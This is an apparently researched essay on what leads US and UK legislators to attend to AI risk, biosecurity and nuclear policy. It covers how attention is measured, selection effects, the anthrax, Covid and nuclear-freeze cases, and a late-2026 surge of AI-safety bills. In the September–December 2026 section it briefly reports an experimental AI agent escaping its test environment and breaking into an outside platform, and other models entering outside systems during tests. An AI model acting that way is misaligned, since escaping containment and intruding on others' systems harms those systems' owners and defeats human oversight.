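# What drives individual legislators' attention to AI risk, biosecurity and nuclear policy

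## What is a lawmaker's attention, and what could explain it?

A catastrophic risk is a risk of death or damage on a national or global scale. Advanced artificial intelligence, biological agents and nuclear weapons all pose such risks, and legislatures have some say over each. AI risk here means the danger that people will cause catastrophic harm by misusing advanced AI or losing control of it. Biosecurity is policy to prevent and prepare for outbreaks of dangerous disease, whether deliberate, accidental or natural. Nuclear policy covers nuclear weapons, the treaties that limit them and government spending on them.

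Any member of the US Congress, a US state legislature or the UK Parliament may take up AI risk, biosecurity or nuclear policy. Few do, and those few differ in training, party, committee seat and district. Their attention could be explained by personal factors, such as what they know, what they care about and whether they listen to experts, or by the influence of their party, committee and voters. Comparing these two kinds of explanation first requires a definition of attention.

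### Attention and position

Attention is the share of a lawmaker's limited time, staff and public activity that goes to an issue, whatever position the lawmaker takes on it. Two senators who each assign an aide to AI risk for three months give the issue equal attention, even if one then introduces a bill requiring companies to test advanced models before release and the other introduces a bill forbidding states to require such tests.

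Hall (1996), in *Participation in Congress*, built a theory on the distinction between two decisions that members of Congress make on every issue, which side to take and how active to be. Political scientists had studied the first far more than the second. Hall followed sixty bills on agriculture, human resources and commerce through subcommittee, committee and floor. On any given issue, most of the members who could have taken part did not, and the self-selected few who did often had different values and interests from the chamber as a whole. The bills concerned domestic policy, so the findings apply to catastrophic risks only by analogy, but there is little reason to expect wider participation on subjects that fewer voters ask about.

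A legislator can sincerely hold a view and do almost nothing about it. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff 2006) gives the example of a committed environmentalist in a first term, with no relevant committee seat, who may put close to no effort into environmental policy. Speeches can pose the opposite problem, showing effort without revealing a position. *The Power of Economic Interests and the Congressional Economic Policy Agenda* (Enns, Kelly and colleagues 2016) counted how often members of Congress mentioned various economic problems, but left out taxation and regulation. Almost everyone wants lower unemployment, so a speech about it shows both a priority and a direction, while a speech about regulation could come from either side. A count of speeches on AI rules has the same problem, because it mixes legislators who want more rules with those who want fewer.

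### How researchers measure it

Nobody can observe how a lawmaker divides a working week, so researchers count the actions that leave a record. Some of these actions take much more effort than others.

Hearings are the most demanding form of attention because a member needs institutional power and colleagues' cooperation to hold one, as McNally (2021) points out in *Reputation-Building Tactics in the Senate and House of Representatives*. They usually mark serious work, but they come late, and Enns and colleagues note that an issue can occupy members for a long time without getting one. Hearings can also miss an individual member's interest. If a junior member badly wants a hearing on pandemic preparedness but the committee chair does not, hearing records won't show that member's interest.

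Any member can introduce a bill (sponsorship), but doing so takes work. The member needs an idea, or has to get one from an outside group, and staff must turn it into legislative language. The sponsor's name then stays on the result. Researchers like sponsorship as a measure because no committee chair can block it, but it can overstate or understate a lawmaker's attention. Gibbs, Crosson and Cameron (2021), in *Message Legislation and the Politics of Virtue Signaling*, analyse "message bills", which have no hope of passing and which members write to show voters something about themselves. The repeated attempts to repeal the Affordable Care Act (the US health insurance law of 2010) are an example. Much real work also never becomes a bill under the name of the member who did it. Volden and Wiseman (2020), in *Foxes vs. Hedgehogs*, use a well-known score of lawmaking effectiveness, based on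 the number of bills a member sponsors, their importance and how far they get. They concede that it gives no credit for moving a colleague's bill along behind the scenes or for overseeing government agencies. A year spent pressing an agency about laboratory safety would therefore add nothing to a lawmaker's score.

Researchers must also choose between counting a member's bills on a topic and calculating what share of the member's bills are on that topic. If attention is a share of limited effort, the share seems right. Volden and Wiseman compute it by sorting bills into 19 broad policy areas. On average, a member's most active area accounts for 34% of their bills in the House and 27% in the Senate. But a member who introduces a single bill in two years has a share of 100%, the same as Melvin Watt, a Democratic representative from North Carolina who once introduced 57 bills in one Congress,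 all on trade. The areas are also too broad for studying catastrophic risks. A bill on screening orders for synthetic DNA would probably be classified under health or technology, along with bills on hospital payments or broadband.

Cosponsoring a bill means adding one's name to a colleague's bill, which requires no new idea or drafting. McNally treats it as extremely easy: a member who already likes the bill need only consider whether anyone will notice and whether anyone will mind. A long list of cosponsors therefore shows that a bill is safe to support, not that many offices are working on it.

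Speeches fall somewhere in between. Floor time is limited, so a speech is some evidence of attention, and members can speak about matters that no committee will take up. Diana DeGette, a Democratic representative from Colorado, gave "women's health Wednesday" speeches, one of McNally's examples of advocacy that a count of bills would miss. But counting speeches means searching text for key words, and the counts can be wrong. The software that split the Congressional Record by speaker dropped every member with a punctuation mark in the name, such as Alfonse D'Amato, until Enns and colleagues fixed it. A search for "artificial intelligence" would also return speeches about jobs, copyright and schools along with the few about catastrophic harm.

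In parliaments, the usual record of a member's attention is the written question, which the member sends to a minister and the government must answer. Questions are numerous enough to support fine distinctions. Martin (2010), in *Using Parliamentary Questions to Measure Constituency Orientation*, analysed the content of 123,762 of them to see how far Irish deputies concentrated on their own constituencies. In Britain the measure has become less stable. The Hansard Society, a charity that works on Parliament, told a Commons committee in *Written Parliamentary Questions* (2026) that MPs tabled an average of 296 questions a sitting day between 2010 and 2024 and 604 in the second half of 2025. Larger staffs and drafting with AI may have contributed, though nobody has shown how much. Ten MPs accounted for 22% of the questions in that half-year. Party also affects how many questions MPs ask, for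 reasons unrelated to their interest in the subject. Among MPs who asked any, those from the governing Labour Party averaged 34 and the rest 124. A rising count of questions about AI could therefore reflect easier drafting, a few prolific members or a change of government rather than more attention to AI. Comparing AI's share of all questions within one party and one period removes some of these effects.

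Signing a statement is the easiest way for a lawmaker to show attention to an issue. The British version is the early day motion (EDM), a formal but non-binding expression of opinion. In *Why I don't sign EDMs*, the MP Twigg writes that signing one takes "virtually no effort" and considers it a substitute for writing to the minister or tabling an amendment. Twigg is defending a refusal to sign and so isn't neutral, but the point about effort is hard to dispute. Sponsoring a motion may still be useful. Kellermann (2013), in *Sponsoring Early Day Motions in the British House of Commons*, found that MPs who sponsored more of them tended to do better at elections, which suggests that the motions help MPs build a reputation with their constituents.

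Social media posts take nearly as little effort and are far more plentiful. Hemphill, Russell and Schöpke-Gonzalez (2020), in *What Drives U.S. Congressional Members' Policy Attention on Twitter?*, trained a classifier to sort more than a million posts by members of Congress into policy areas. Differences between the parties, the chambers, and men and women were statistically significant but small, so most of the variation must come from elsewhere. Posts show within days when a member turned to a subject, but they measure what an office wants people to see and leave out private meetings and amendments it doesn't publicize.

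These counts measure attention only indirectly. Evidence that a lawmaker works on a risk is strongest when both high-effort and low-effort activities show it. A study that relies only on cosponsorships or posts supports a much weaker claim than one that finds bills and hearings.

### Goals and resources

The standard account of what lawmakers want comes from the political scientist Richard Fenno's *Congressmen in Committees* (1973). Fenno drew on hundreds of interviews with members and staff, and concluded that members pursue three main goals: re-election, good public policy, and influence inside the chamber. The mix varied by committee. *Congressional Committees* (Evans 2011) recounts that members joined the Interior and Post Office committees mostly to help constituents and get re-elected. They joined Education and Labor or Foreign Affairs to promote their view of good policy, and Appropriations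 or Ways and Means for influence. Evans adds that the early committee studies date from a period of unusually weak party conflict. The three goals remain a useful list, but committee members are less independent now than in the 1960s because party leaders control far more.

Goals explain why a member might want to act, but not what allows them to. Hall's *Participation and Purpose in Committee Decision Making* (1987) used staff interviews and the records of one House committee, Education and Labor, to explain participation as a combination of interest and resources. Different interests drew members in on different issues. But members of the subcommittee handling a bill, especially its leaders, had better information, more staff help and better lines of communication, while newcomers faced constraints that had little to do with how much they cared.

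Hall and Deardorff treat a lawmaker's resources like a household budget. A lawmaker's office has a fixed amount of time, staff and knowledge, so more progress on one issue means less on others. The lawmaker divides these resources according to how much progress on each issue is worth to the lawmaker personally and to constituents. Outside experts and lobbyists can add to the office's resources by supplying analysis, drafting and political intelligence.

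The way help is supplied affects how much work an office does on an issue. An office that receives a finished speech on pandemic preparedness saves a day of staff time, but it may well spend most of that day on another issue, such as farm prices. Help given only in proportion to the office's own work on an issue, like a matching grant, increases effort on that issue much more reliably.

### An illustrative rule

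Fenno's goals and Hall's resources fit into one line. A lawmaker takes up an issue when

V + P + S > C

where V is the votes the lawmaker expects to gain, P the value the lawmaker personally places on the policy outcome, S the standing gained among colleagues, and C the cost in time and staff, including the other work that has to wait. The rule is an illustration. Nobody has measured its terms on a common scale, and real offices choose how much to do as well as whether to do anything.

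Suppose the issue is a bill that would make sellers of synthetic DNA check their orders for dangerous sequences. The points below are invented.

| Lawmaker | V | P | S | Total gain | C | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary member | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 8 | No bill |
| Trained biologist | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 | Bill |
| Member with a strong conviction | 1 | 7 | 1 | 9 | 8 | Bill |
| Member of the health committee | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 6 | Bill |
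| Member whose voters are worried | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 8 | Bill |

The ordinary member falls three points short of the threshold for introducing the bill. The biologist cares no more about the issue but can read the technical papers without help, so the work takes half the effort. A member with strong convictions faces the same effort as the ordinary member but values the outcome more. A member on the relevant committee gets two smaller benefits. Expert staff reduce the effort, and colleagues take the bill more seriously, which adds to the member's standing. A member with worried voters gains only votes. The last four all introduce the same bill, word for word, and each exceeds the threshold by one point, so the bill alone doesn't show why a lawmaker introduced it.

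There may also be no single cause. If the ordinary member had half of the biologist's training, the cost would be 6, and the gain of 5 would still be too small. If the same member instead had half of the extra conviction, P would be 5, and the gain of 7 would still be less than the cost of 8. With both, the gain of 7 exceeds the cost of 6 and the bill appears. It can't be attributed to expertise or motivation alone, because neither would have been enough without the other. In practice the two also occur together, since a doctor who has worked through an epidemic probably has lower costs and a higher P.

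Acts that demand little of lawmakers make it even harder to tell what explains their attention. If adding a name to the bill brings a fifth of each gain, one point in all, and the drawbacks subtract half a point, then even the ordinary member signs. This is one reason to expect many cosponsors but few champions, lawmakers who put sustained effort into an issue and recruit colleagues to it.

The four sponsors would respond differently if conditions changed. If the subject left the news, the member with worried voters would drop it and the other three would carry on. A member who lost the committee seat might stop, but the biologist would still have their knowledge of biology.

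### Why catastrophic risks are a hard case

A new road easily satisfies the rule. It is certain to be built, the district gets most of the benefit, and the member can stand in front of the finished road. Work to reduce catastrophic risks is less certain to produce a result, gives the district a smaller share of the benefit, and leaves the member with less to show.

P is the product of how bad the disaster would be, how likely it is, and the proportion by which the bill would reduce that likelihood. If two lawmakers dread a man-made pandemic equally, but one puts the chance at 10% and the other at 0.1%, the first will value the same bill a hundred times as much. When experts disagree about the probability, as they do over AI, a lawmaker has few ways to tell who is right and some freedom to choose the expert whose estimate suits them. Because P depends on what the lawmaker believes, knowledge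 can change P as well as C.

A US House member represents roughly one 435th of the population, so a law that makes the whole country safer delivers well under 1% of its protection to the voters who could reward its author. The share is even smaller when the danger is global, yet the member's office supplies all the staff time. Nuclear policy is a partial exception because bases, laboratories and weapons plants employ people in particular districts. This gives some members a strong electoral reason to attend to nuclear weapons, though not necessarily to the risk of nuclear war.

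Successful prevention is also invisible. Suppose a law cuts the chance of some disaster over ten years from 2% to 1%, and imagine a hundred such decades. In 98 of them the disaster would not have happened anyway, in one the law prevents it, and in one it happens despite the law. People living through the decade in which the law worked cannot tell it from the 98, so they have no reason to thank anyone. In the decade with the disaster, the law looks like a failure. Halving the risk is a large achievement, but the legislator who wrote the law gets no visible credit for it in any of the hundred decades.

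If V is usually near zero, the rule predicts that conviction, low cost and standing will matter more here than they do for roads or crop prices. This depends on V staying small, and a frightening event can raise it suddenly. Scarcity may also help a member who takes up a neglected danger. McNally reasons that rarer acts are more visible, so such a member has less competition to be known as the person who understands it.

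### Selection effects and how to reduce them

Researchers cannot tell from a single act why a lawmaker did it, so they compare many lawmakers to see whether those with science degrees, committee seats or expert briefings do more. The main obstacle is the selection effect, a misleading correlation that arises because people who already care about an issue choose the role or meeting being studied.

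A hypothetical example shows how large this selection effect can be. Of a hundred lawmakers, twenty care about biosecurity and introduce two bills each, while the other eighty introduce none. An institute holds a briefing that changes nobody's behaviour. Fifteen of the twenty attend, along with five of the eighty. Attendees average 1.5 bills and the others 0.125, a twelvefold difference that comes entirely from who chose to attend.

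Groups that help lawmakers also choose whom to help. In Hall and Deardorff's theory, lobbyists concentrate on their strongest allies because help is wasted on legislators who won't use it. Hall and Miler (2008), in *What Happens After the Alarm?*, tested this idea on revisions of US clean air rules in the late 1990s, using interest groups' records and interviews with the main lobbyists. The groups chose friendly legislators to help, and the help mobilised them. Selection and a real effect can therefore occur together, and simply comparing lawmakers who had help with those who had none would attribute the whole difference to the help, even though selection explains part of it.

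One remedy is to follow the same member over time. Enns and colleagues did this with campaign money and found that when a member came to rely more on upper-income interests, the member afterwards talked more about the problems those interests stress. Because each member is compared only with themselves, fixed differences between members in upbringing, schooling and temperament cannot explain the change. But something else may have changed at the same time. In *Who Leads?*, Barberá, Casas and colleagues (2019) traced day by day whether legislators or the public moved first on an issue, and they acknowledge that good timing data cannot rule out an unobserved cause behind both. The method also cannot test the effect of anything that stays constant. A lawmaker who arrived with a physics degree has it in every year of the data, so there are no earlier years without it to compare.

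Committee requests can help separate the effect of a seat from a member's prior interest in the subject. Members ask for the seats they want, and Evans reports that their requests follow their districts and earlier careers. A researcher who has the request lists can compare members who asked for a seat and got it with members who asked and did not. Both groups wanted the subject, so a later difference between them is more likely to come from the seat itself. If members placed on a committee they never requested start introducing bills in its field, prior interest is an unlikely reason. The comparison is still imperfect, because party leaders do not assign seats at random and may favour the applicants they expect to work hardest.

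Random assignment avoids this selection problem. In a field experiment, the researcher chooses at random which lawmakers receive, say, a briefing. If the invented hundred were split this way, each half should contain about ten of the twenty who care. Both halves would then average about 0.4 bills, correctly showing that the briefing had no effect. In a small legislature, chance can still produce uneven groups, and lawmakers who ignore an invitation must still be counted in the invited group, or selection bias returns. The greater limit is on what a researcher can assign. A researcher can randomly assign a memo or a meeting with a scientist, but cannot give a sitting senator a doctorate in biology or a different party. An experiment on briefings therefore tests the effect of new information, which is only a small part of what a trained biologist brings to the job.

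## How much attention do these risks get, and when does it rise?

Of the three risks, attention to AI is the easiest to count, though most counts cover AI policy in general. Mentions of AI in the Congressional Record more than tripled from the 2017–18 Congress to the next, according to *The AI Index 2021 Report* (2021). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 5 witnesses at congressional hearings on AI in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, and still 102 in 2025. *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, from the partisan outlet Raw Story, describes a lull in Congress between the Senate's closed AI briefings of 2023–24 and the spring of 2026, but the witness count suggests that committees kept holding hearings after the Senate's leaders stopped organising events.

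State legislatures passed 416 AI laws between 2016 and 2025, based on adding up Stanford HAI's state totals, while Congress passed 25. A third of the state laws came from California, Maryland, Virginia and Utah. Most of the state laws concern matters such as deepfakes, chatbots and discrimination. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, is one of the few about AI risk. It requires developers of large models to disclose their safety protocols and report incidents.

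In Congress, too, AI risk is a small part of the discussion about AI. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young held nine closed "AI Insight Forums". The four senators, who called themselves the Senate AI Working Group, counted more than 150 experts among the participants. Only one forum was devoted to doomsday scenarios. Omaar (2023) addressed that forum on behalf of a technology think tank in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*.

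A single meeting can also mix the two subjects, so a count of AI meetings would not separate them. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* describes a House roundtable in April 2026 at which members voiced fears of destruction, while Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, asked about AI in the war with Iran, AI's energy use and the climate.

*What Washington Says About AGI*, a blog post about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people), found that roughly 20 of the 535 members of Congress take AGI seriously. It used one language model to search for every member's public statements and another to score them, and it describes the scores as subjective and noisy. Fewer still worry about catastrophe, because the 20 include Rick Crawford and Brett Guthrie, two House Republicans whose only stated concern is that China might reach AGI first.

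Attention to biosecurity and nuclear weapons is harder to measure. Hearings on disease outbreaks are scattered across health, agriculture and homeland security committees. The defence committees must deal with nuclear weapons in every annual budget, whether or not anyone is worried about nuclear war, so a count of hearings would be high even in the quietest years. Member groups give a rough idea of which legislators do more than routine business requires. A congressional working group on nuclear weapons and arms control has had four co-chairs: senators Ed Markey and Jeff Merkley and representatives Don Beyer and John Garamendi. Susan Brooks and Anna Eshoo led the House's biodefence caucus, and both have since retired.

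### The same few names

The largest group so far is the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which George Whitesides, Nathaniel Moran and Don Beyer launched on 19 November 2026. A caucus is an informal group of members that has no power over bills. It plans to endorse bipartisan bills, brief members after AI incidents and give members outside the relevant committees a way to contribute, according to Rep. George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026). The caucus began with 29 members (21 Democrats and 8 Republicans), just under 7% of the House. Ten are from California, which has 12% of the seats. Three of the eight Republicans are from Utah.

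Joining a caucus takes little work, so 29 is roughly an upper limit on the number of representatives who champion the issue. Far fewer repeatedly take on more demanding roles. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) records that ten representatives wrote to House leaders on 16 September asking for urgent AI legislation. Six of the ten later became founding members of the caucus. Trahan and Jay Obernolte also lead the main House bill on AI risk, and Ted Lieu leads another with Moran. Beyer co-chairs the caucus and has also co-chaired the nuclear group. So perhaps half a dozen of the 435 representatives do much of the visible House work on AI risk.

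Hall found the same concentration on ordinary bills, so it isn't peculiar to catastrophic risk. But when so few members work on an issue, one retirement can matter a great deal. Senator Mitt Romney, for example, left the Senate about two weeks after he and four colleagues introduced a December 2024 bill on the danger that advanced AI would help people make biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons.

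### Anthrax and Covid-19

In October 2001 an aide to Tom Daschle, then the Senate majority leader, opened a letter full of anthrax spores. Another was addressed to Senator Patrick Leahy. The attacks killed five people in all and made 17 ill, and the Senate building where Daschle's staff worked stayed closed for about three months.

Congress had done some work on bioterrorism before this. In 2000 it passed a law on public health emergencies sponsored by senators Bill Frist and Edward Kennedy. Within a little over five years of the letters, it passed three major laws. Frist and Kennedy led a bill much larger than their earlier one, and a version of it became the Bioterrorism Act of June 2002 with almost no votes against. Project BioShield followed in 2004, with $5.6 billion over ten years to buy vaccines and treatments. In 2006 the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act set up an agency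 to develop them.

The anthrax letters don't fully explain Congress's response. The first were mailed a week after the attacks of 11 September, when Congress was ready to legislate against almost any form of terrorism, and fear of bird flu helped the 2006 law pass. The alarm also faded, though the money and agencies remained. In January 2010 a commission on weapons of mass destruction, led by the former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent, gave the government an F for its readiness to respond to a biological attack and Congress another F for its failure to reform oversight.

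Covid-19 killed more than a million Americans, but interest in preventing the next pandemic faded quickly. In 2020 members of Congress introduced hundreds of bills that mentioned the virus, but most dealt with wages, hospitals, schools and loans. Counting them all would overstate attention to biosecurity, just as counting every deepfake bill would overstate attention to AI risk. In 2021 President Biden proposed $30 billion over four years for pandemic preparedness. The large spending law that Democrats passed along party lines in August 2022 included none of that money. A more modest bill by Senators Patty Murray and Richard Burr, the PREVENT Pandemics Act, became law that December, after congressional leaders had dropped its plan for an independent inquiry into the pandemic. In September 2023 Congress let parts of the 2006 preparedness law expire.

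Attention doesn't rise in proportion to deaths. One possible reason is that anthrax threatened senators and their staff in their own offices, and a malicious attacker is an easy enemy to unite against, whereas Covid-19 soon became a partisan quarrel over masks, vaccines and the virus's origin. Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered. Burr, who had sponsored the 2006 law, retired from the Senate in January 2023, which may have contributed to the delay in renewing it, but a dispute over drug shortages also held up the renewal.

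There was continuity among the legislators who wrote the laws. Senators Frist and Kennedy were already interested in bioterrorism before the anthrax letters, which made their Senate colleagues suddenly willing to vote for legislation on it.

### The nuclear freeze

The rise in the early 1980s followed several developments rather than a single event. Relations with the Soviet Union had worsened, the Reagan administration was building up the US arsenal, and some officials talked as if the country could survive a nuclear war. Activists asked both sides to freeze the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. They started with town meetings and local ballots, and in June 1982 their rally in New York drew about a million people.

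Senators Kennedy and Mark Hatfield had introduced a freeze resolution that March, and more than a hundred representatives backed it. The House narrowly rejected a freeze in 1982 and passed one in 1983. Hatfield, too, had started early. He had proposed a freeze in 1979, as an amendment to an arms treaty, when few colleagues showed any interest.

The peak lasted about three years. After Reagan was re-elected in 1984 and arms talks resumed, the freeze dropped out of the news and most of its cosponsors moved to other subjects. Markey, who led the freeze campaign in the House, was still introducing bills on nuclear weapons four decades later. This pattern fits the illustrative rule in the previous section, that members who take up an issue to win votes drop it when voters lose interest.

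### September to December 2026

Counts of bills and hearings take months to compile, so the evidence that attention to AI rose in late 2026 comes from a series of dated reports. In July, before the event that drew most of the coverage, an experimental OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had entered outside systems during tests. Rep. Greg Casar published a letter asking the Speaker of the House for hearings on these incidents. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) linked the new proposals in both parties to the same incidents.

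On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and to pause the development of advanced AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

The following week Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote in a post that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that the post had more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within ten years at over 10%.

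Congress reacted within days. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar was working on a bill with Republicans Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and John Thune, the majority leader. Cruz said the bill would address catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats". That is a narrow version of AI risk that leaves out the question of whether people could lose control of AI.

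More details of the draft emerged on 14 September. It would put AI companies under a "duty of care" and let the commerce secretary demand proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). It would also let the government stop the release of unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). A senator could therefore support the bill because they fear AI or because they want to remove the states' rules.

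Others pushed their own bills. On 15 September, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had demanded a vote on theirs. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana planned to introduce a bill for an AI "kill switch" the next day. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators did not expect Kennedy's bill or the Hawley and Sanders bills to advance.

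President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, and Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before a six-week election recess. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the bipartisan Senate talks were at a standstill by 29 September. Cruz said that the committee could not take up a bill until after the election.

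| Proposal | Leading members | First public | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal programme to evaluate advanced AI (S.2938) | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | September 2025 | In committee |
| FRONTIER Act: transparency, independent safety reviews, incident reports | Trahan (D), Obernolte (R) | July 2026 | In committee |
| Human-operated kill switch, House bill | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Before the Coxon warning | In committee |
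| Ban on superintelligence, new AI department | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | 3 September 2026; unveiled 23 September | In committee |
| Kill switch, Senate bill | Kennedy (R) | Mid-September 2026 | No vote |
| Duty of care, power to block models | Klobuchar (D), Cruz (R), Thune (R) | 10 September 2026 | Talks stalled, no agreed bill |

The election changed the AI bills' prospects, though the bills themselves had not advanced. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported that they were still in committee and that Democrats were due to take control of both chambers in January. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, was already calling for a joint committee on AI safety, modelled on the one Congress created for atomic energy in 1946.

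At least four of the six proposals in the table were public before Coxon resigned, and S.2938 was almost a year old, so the warning can't have prompted them. It made them newsworthy, and it probably drew in members who had been working on other issues. Much of the new activity took little effort, such as letters, posts, statements and announcements. This was partly because the House was in recess, so members could not have held hearings there in October.

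### What a sudden rise can and cannot reveal

The whole chamber became more active between 31 August and 16 September. Fixed traits of members of Congress, such as schooling, cannot explain this increase, so the explanation has to be something that changed.

Coxon's post may have persuaded some members that the danger was more likely than they had thought, and so made them value a bill more. It may have persuaded others that voters had noticed the danger. Draft bills were also already in circulation, so joining in took less work than it would have a year before. A chamber-wide total cannot separate these effects.

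The electoral calendar provides weak evidence. None of the seven senators in the table was defending a Senate seat in November 2026. With 35 of 100 seats on the ballot, a random group of seven senators would include nobody defending a seat about one time in twenty. Fear of losing the next election is a poor explanation for these seven senators' attention, though they may have had other offices in mind. Senators who weren't running also had more time in September.

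Fixed traits could still determine who was working on the problem before the alarm and who stays with it afterwards. A rough test is to check which of the fourteen people who led the work of late 2026 (the twelve members in the table, plus Whitesides and Beyer) had worked on AI risk before 2025.

Four legislators have clearly paid attention to these risks. Blumenthal chaired a series of Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, with Hawley as the senior Republican. At the first, Hawley asked whether AI would turn out more like the printing press or the atom bomb. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of these hearings, argues that industry witnesses presented AI as unstoppable, and that Blumenthal came to doubt that Congress would ever pass a law to slow it. He continued his work on AI anyway. Lieu and Beyer were among the sponsors of a 2023 bill to stop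 AI from launching nuclear weapons without human control.

Five more legislators had worked on AI but addressed catastrophic risk only lightly or not at all. Cruz chaired a Senate hearing on AI in 2016. Thune and Klobuchar wrote a bill on AI accountability in 2023. Obernolte led a House task force on AI in 2024, with Lieu as co-chair. Kennedy raised catastrophic risk in one question in 2023, when he asked witnesses to suppose that part of the AI community might kill everyone, on purpose or by accident, and to say what rules they would write.

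The remaining five, Sanders, Casar, Trahan, Moran and Whitesides, have no comparable record from before 2025. Whitesides entered Congress only in January 2025, as did six other founding members of the caucus.

This group is small and includes only members whose efforts reached the news or a press release. The 2024 House task force gives a somewhat fairer comparison, because party leaders named its 24 members two years before the alarm. Eight of them, about a third, were founding members of the caucus in 2026, compared with roughly 4% of the other representatives who were in the House in both years. Interest in 2024 was therefore a good guide to who would sign up in 2026. The task force covered AI policy in general, and leaders presumably picked people who already cared about the subject, so the gap doesn't show that serving on it made anyone care.

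Some legislators who showed early interest did not stay prominent. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes a 2024 call by Schumer, Rounds, Heinrich and Young for an analysis of how likely AGI was and how great its risks would be. None of the four leads a bill in the table. In June 2025 Beall (2025) told a House committee on competition with China that the race to superintelligence was "humanity against time and our own creation". Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports that Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said the testimony had probably scared many of the members present, and that Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked what would happen if a state lost control of such a system. Neither was among the caucus's founders seventeen months later. Alarm at a hearing seems to predict later prominence less well than earlier work does.

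A better test begins on 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends. Every bill in the table that has not become law will expire that day, and a member who still wants one will have to reintroduce it. If the rise was mostly about publicity, the members who joined in September should be the least likely to do so. The change of majority will complicate the comparison because Democrats will gain committee chairs and staff at the same time, so it is best to compare returning members within each party.

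## Does technical training lead lawmakers to technical risks?

Technical training might explain which members were already working on AI before attention to it jumped in September 2026, but it cannot explain the jump. Training may make it easier to engage with the subject, because a lawmaker who can follow a technical paper needs less help from staff. Or it may only reflect an earlier interest. Someone fascinated by computers at eighteen tends to study them, and might well have taken an interest in AI policy even with a law degree.

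Some members are reluctant to have their offices spend time learning about AI. After Anthropic staff warned of extinction, the senior Democrat on one congressional committee said anonymously that "it would be a waste" for the office's staff to learn about AI at length, and wanted a new select committee to do it instead (Solender 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). A member with a computer science degree has already done some of that learning.

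If technical training makes these risks easier to work on, courses and expert staff should increase attention among members already in office. If training is instead a sign of prior interest, courses will mostly attract members who would have done the work anyway.

### Science graduates in the House of Commons

The closest test is a British study of private members' bills, which MPs outside the government introduce and which seldom become law. *The impact of a STEM background on MPs' legislative behaviour* (Myers and Coffé, 2021) covers the Parliament of 2015 to 2017, when 93 of the 541 MPs with degrees (17%) had one in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM). Myers and Coffé recorded whether each MP had presented or cosponsored at least one bill on a STEM subject, and what share of the MP's proposals were on such subjects. They controlled for the MP's gender, age, party, frontbench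 posts, parliamentary experience and total number of bills, and for how educated and urban the constituency was.

A science background made no significant difference to whether an MP proposed any science bills. Only MPs who had both studied a science and worked in one devoted a larger share of their proposals to science. Myers and Coffé estimate that share at 35%, compared with 25% for an MP without that background.

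Even this difference appeared only among cosponsors, not among the MPs who presented the bills. Myers and Coffé suggest that MPs without scientific training recruit scientists as cosponsors to make a bill look better informed. If so, part of the gap reflects other MPs' wish for credibility rather than the scientists' own interest. The analysis could also easily have missed a moderate effect among presenters, because the 58 science bills had at most 58 presenters, while each bill could have up to eleven cosponsors.

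Among women, a science degree was associated with a greater chance of proposing a science bill and a larger share of such bills, but among men it was associated with a lower chance and a smaller share. Women with science degrees had a 72% chance of proposing at least one science bill, compared with 30% for men with science degrees. The share of science bills was 39% for these women and 12% for these men.

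Myers and Coffé offer two explanations. Women face more obstacles on the way into science, so those who persist may care about it more, which would be a selection effect. The other explanation is that the women's training matched the available bills more often. Of the 58 bills, 38 were about the life sciences, mainly healthcare. About 13% of the women had worked in the life sciences and 11% had studied them, compared with 3% of the men in each case.

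Healthcare probably dominated because voters ask their MPs about it more than about most science. Every constituency has patients and a hospital within reach, and medical charities are keen to suggest bills. Far fewer people write to their MP about particle physics or the safety of computer models. In the illustrative rule, a health bill has a higher V.

The British result mostly concerns people with medical knowledge and bills on medical subjects, so it has some bearing on biosecurity, at least on preparing for outbreaks. All the other sciences together accounted for 20 bills, which is too few to show whether physicists take up nuclear weapons or programmers take up AI. Hardly any MPs were proposing bills on AI risk in 2015 anyway.

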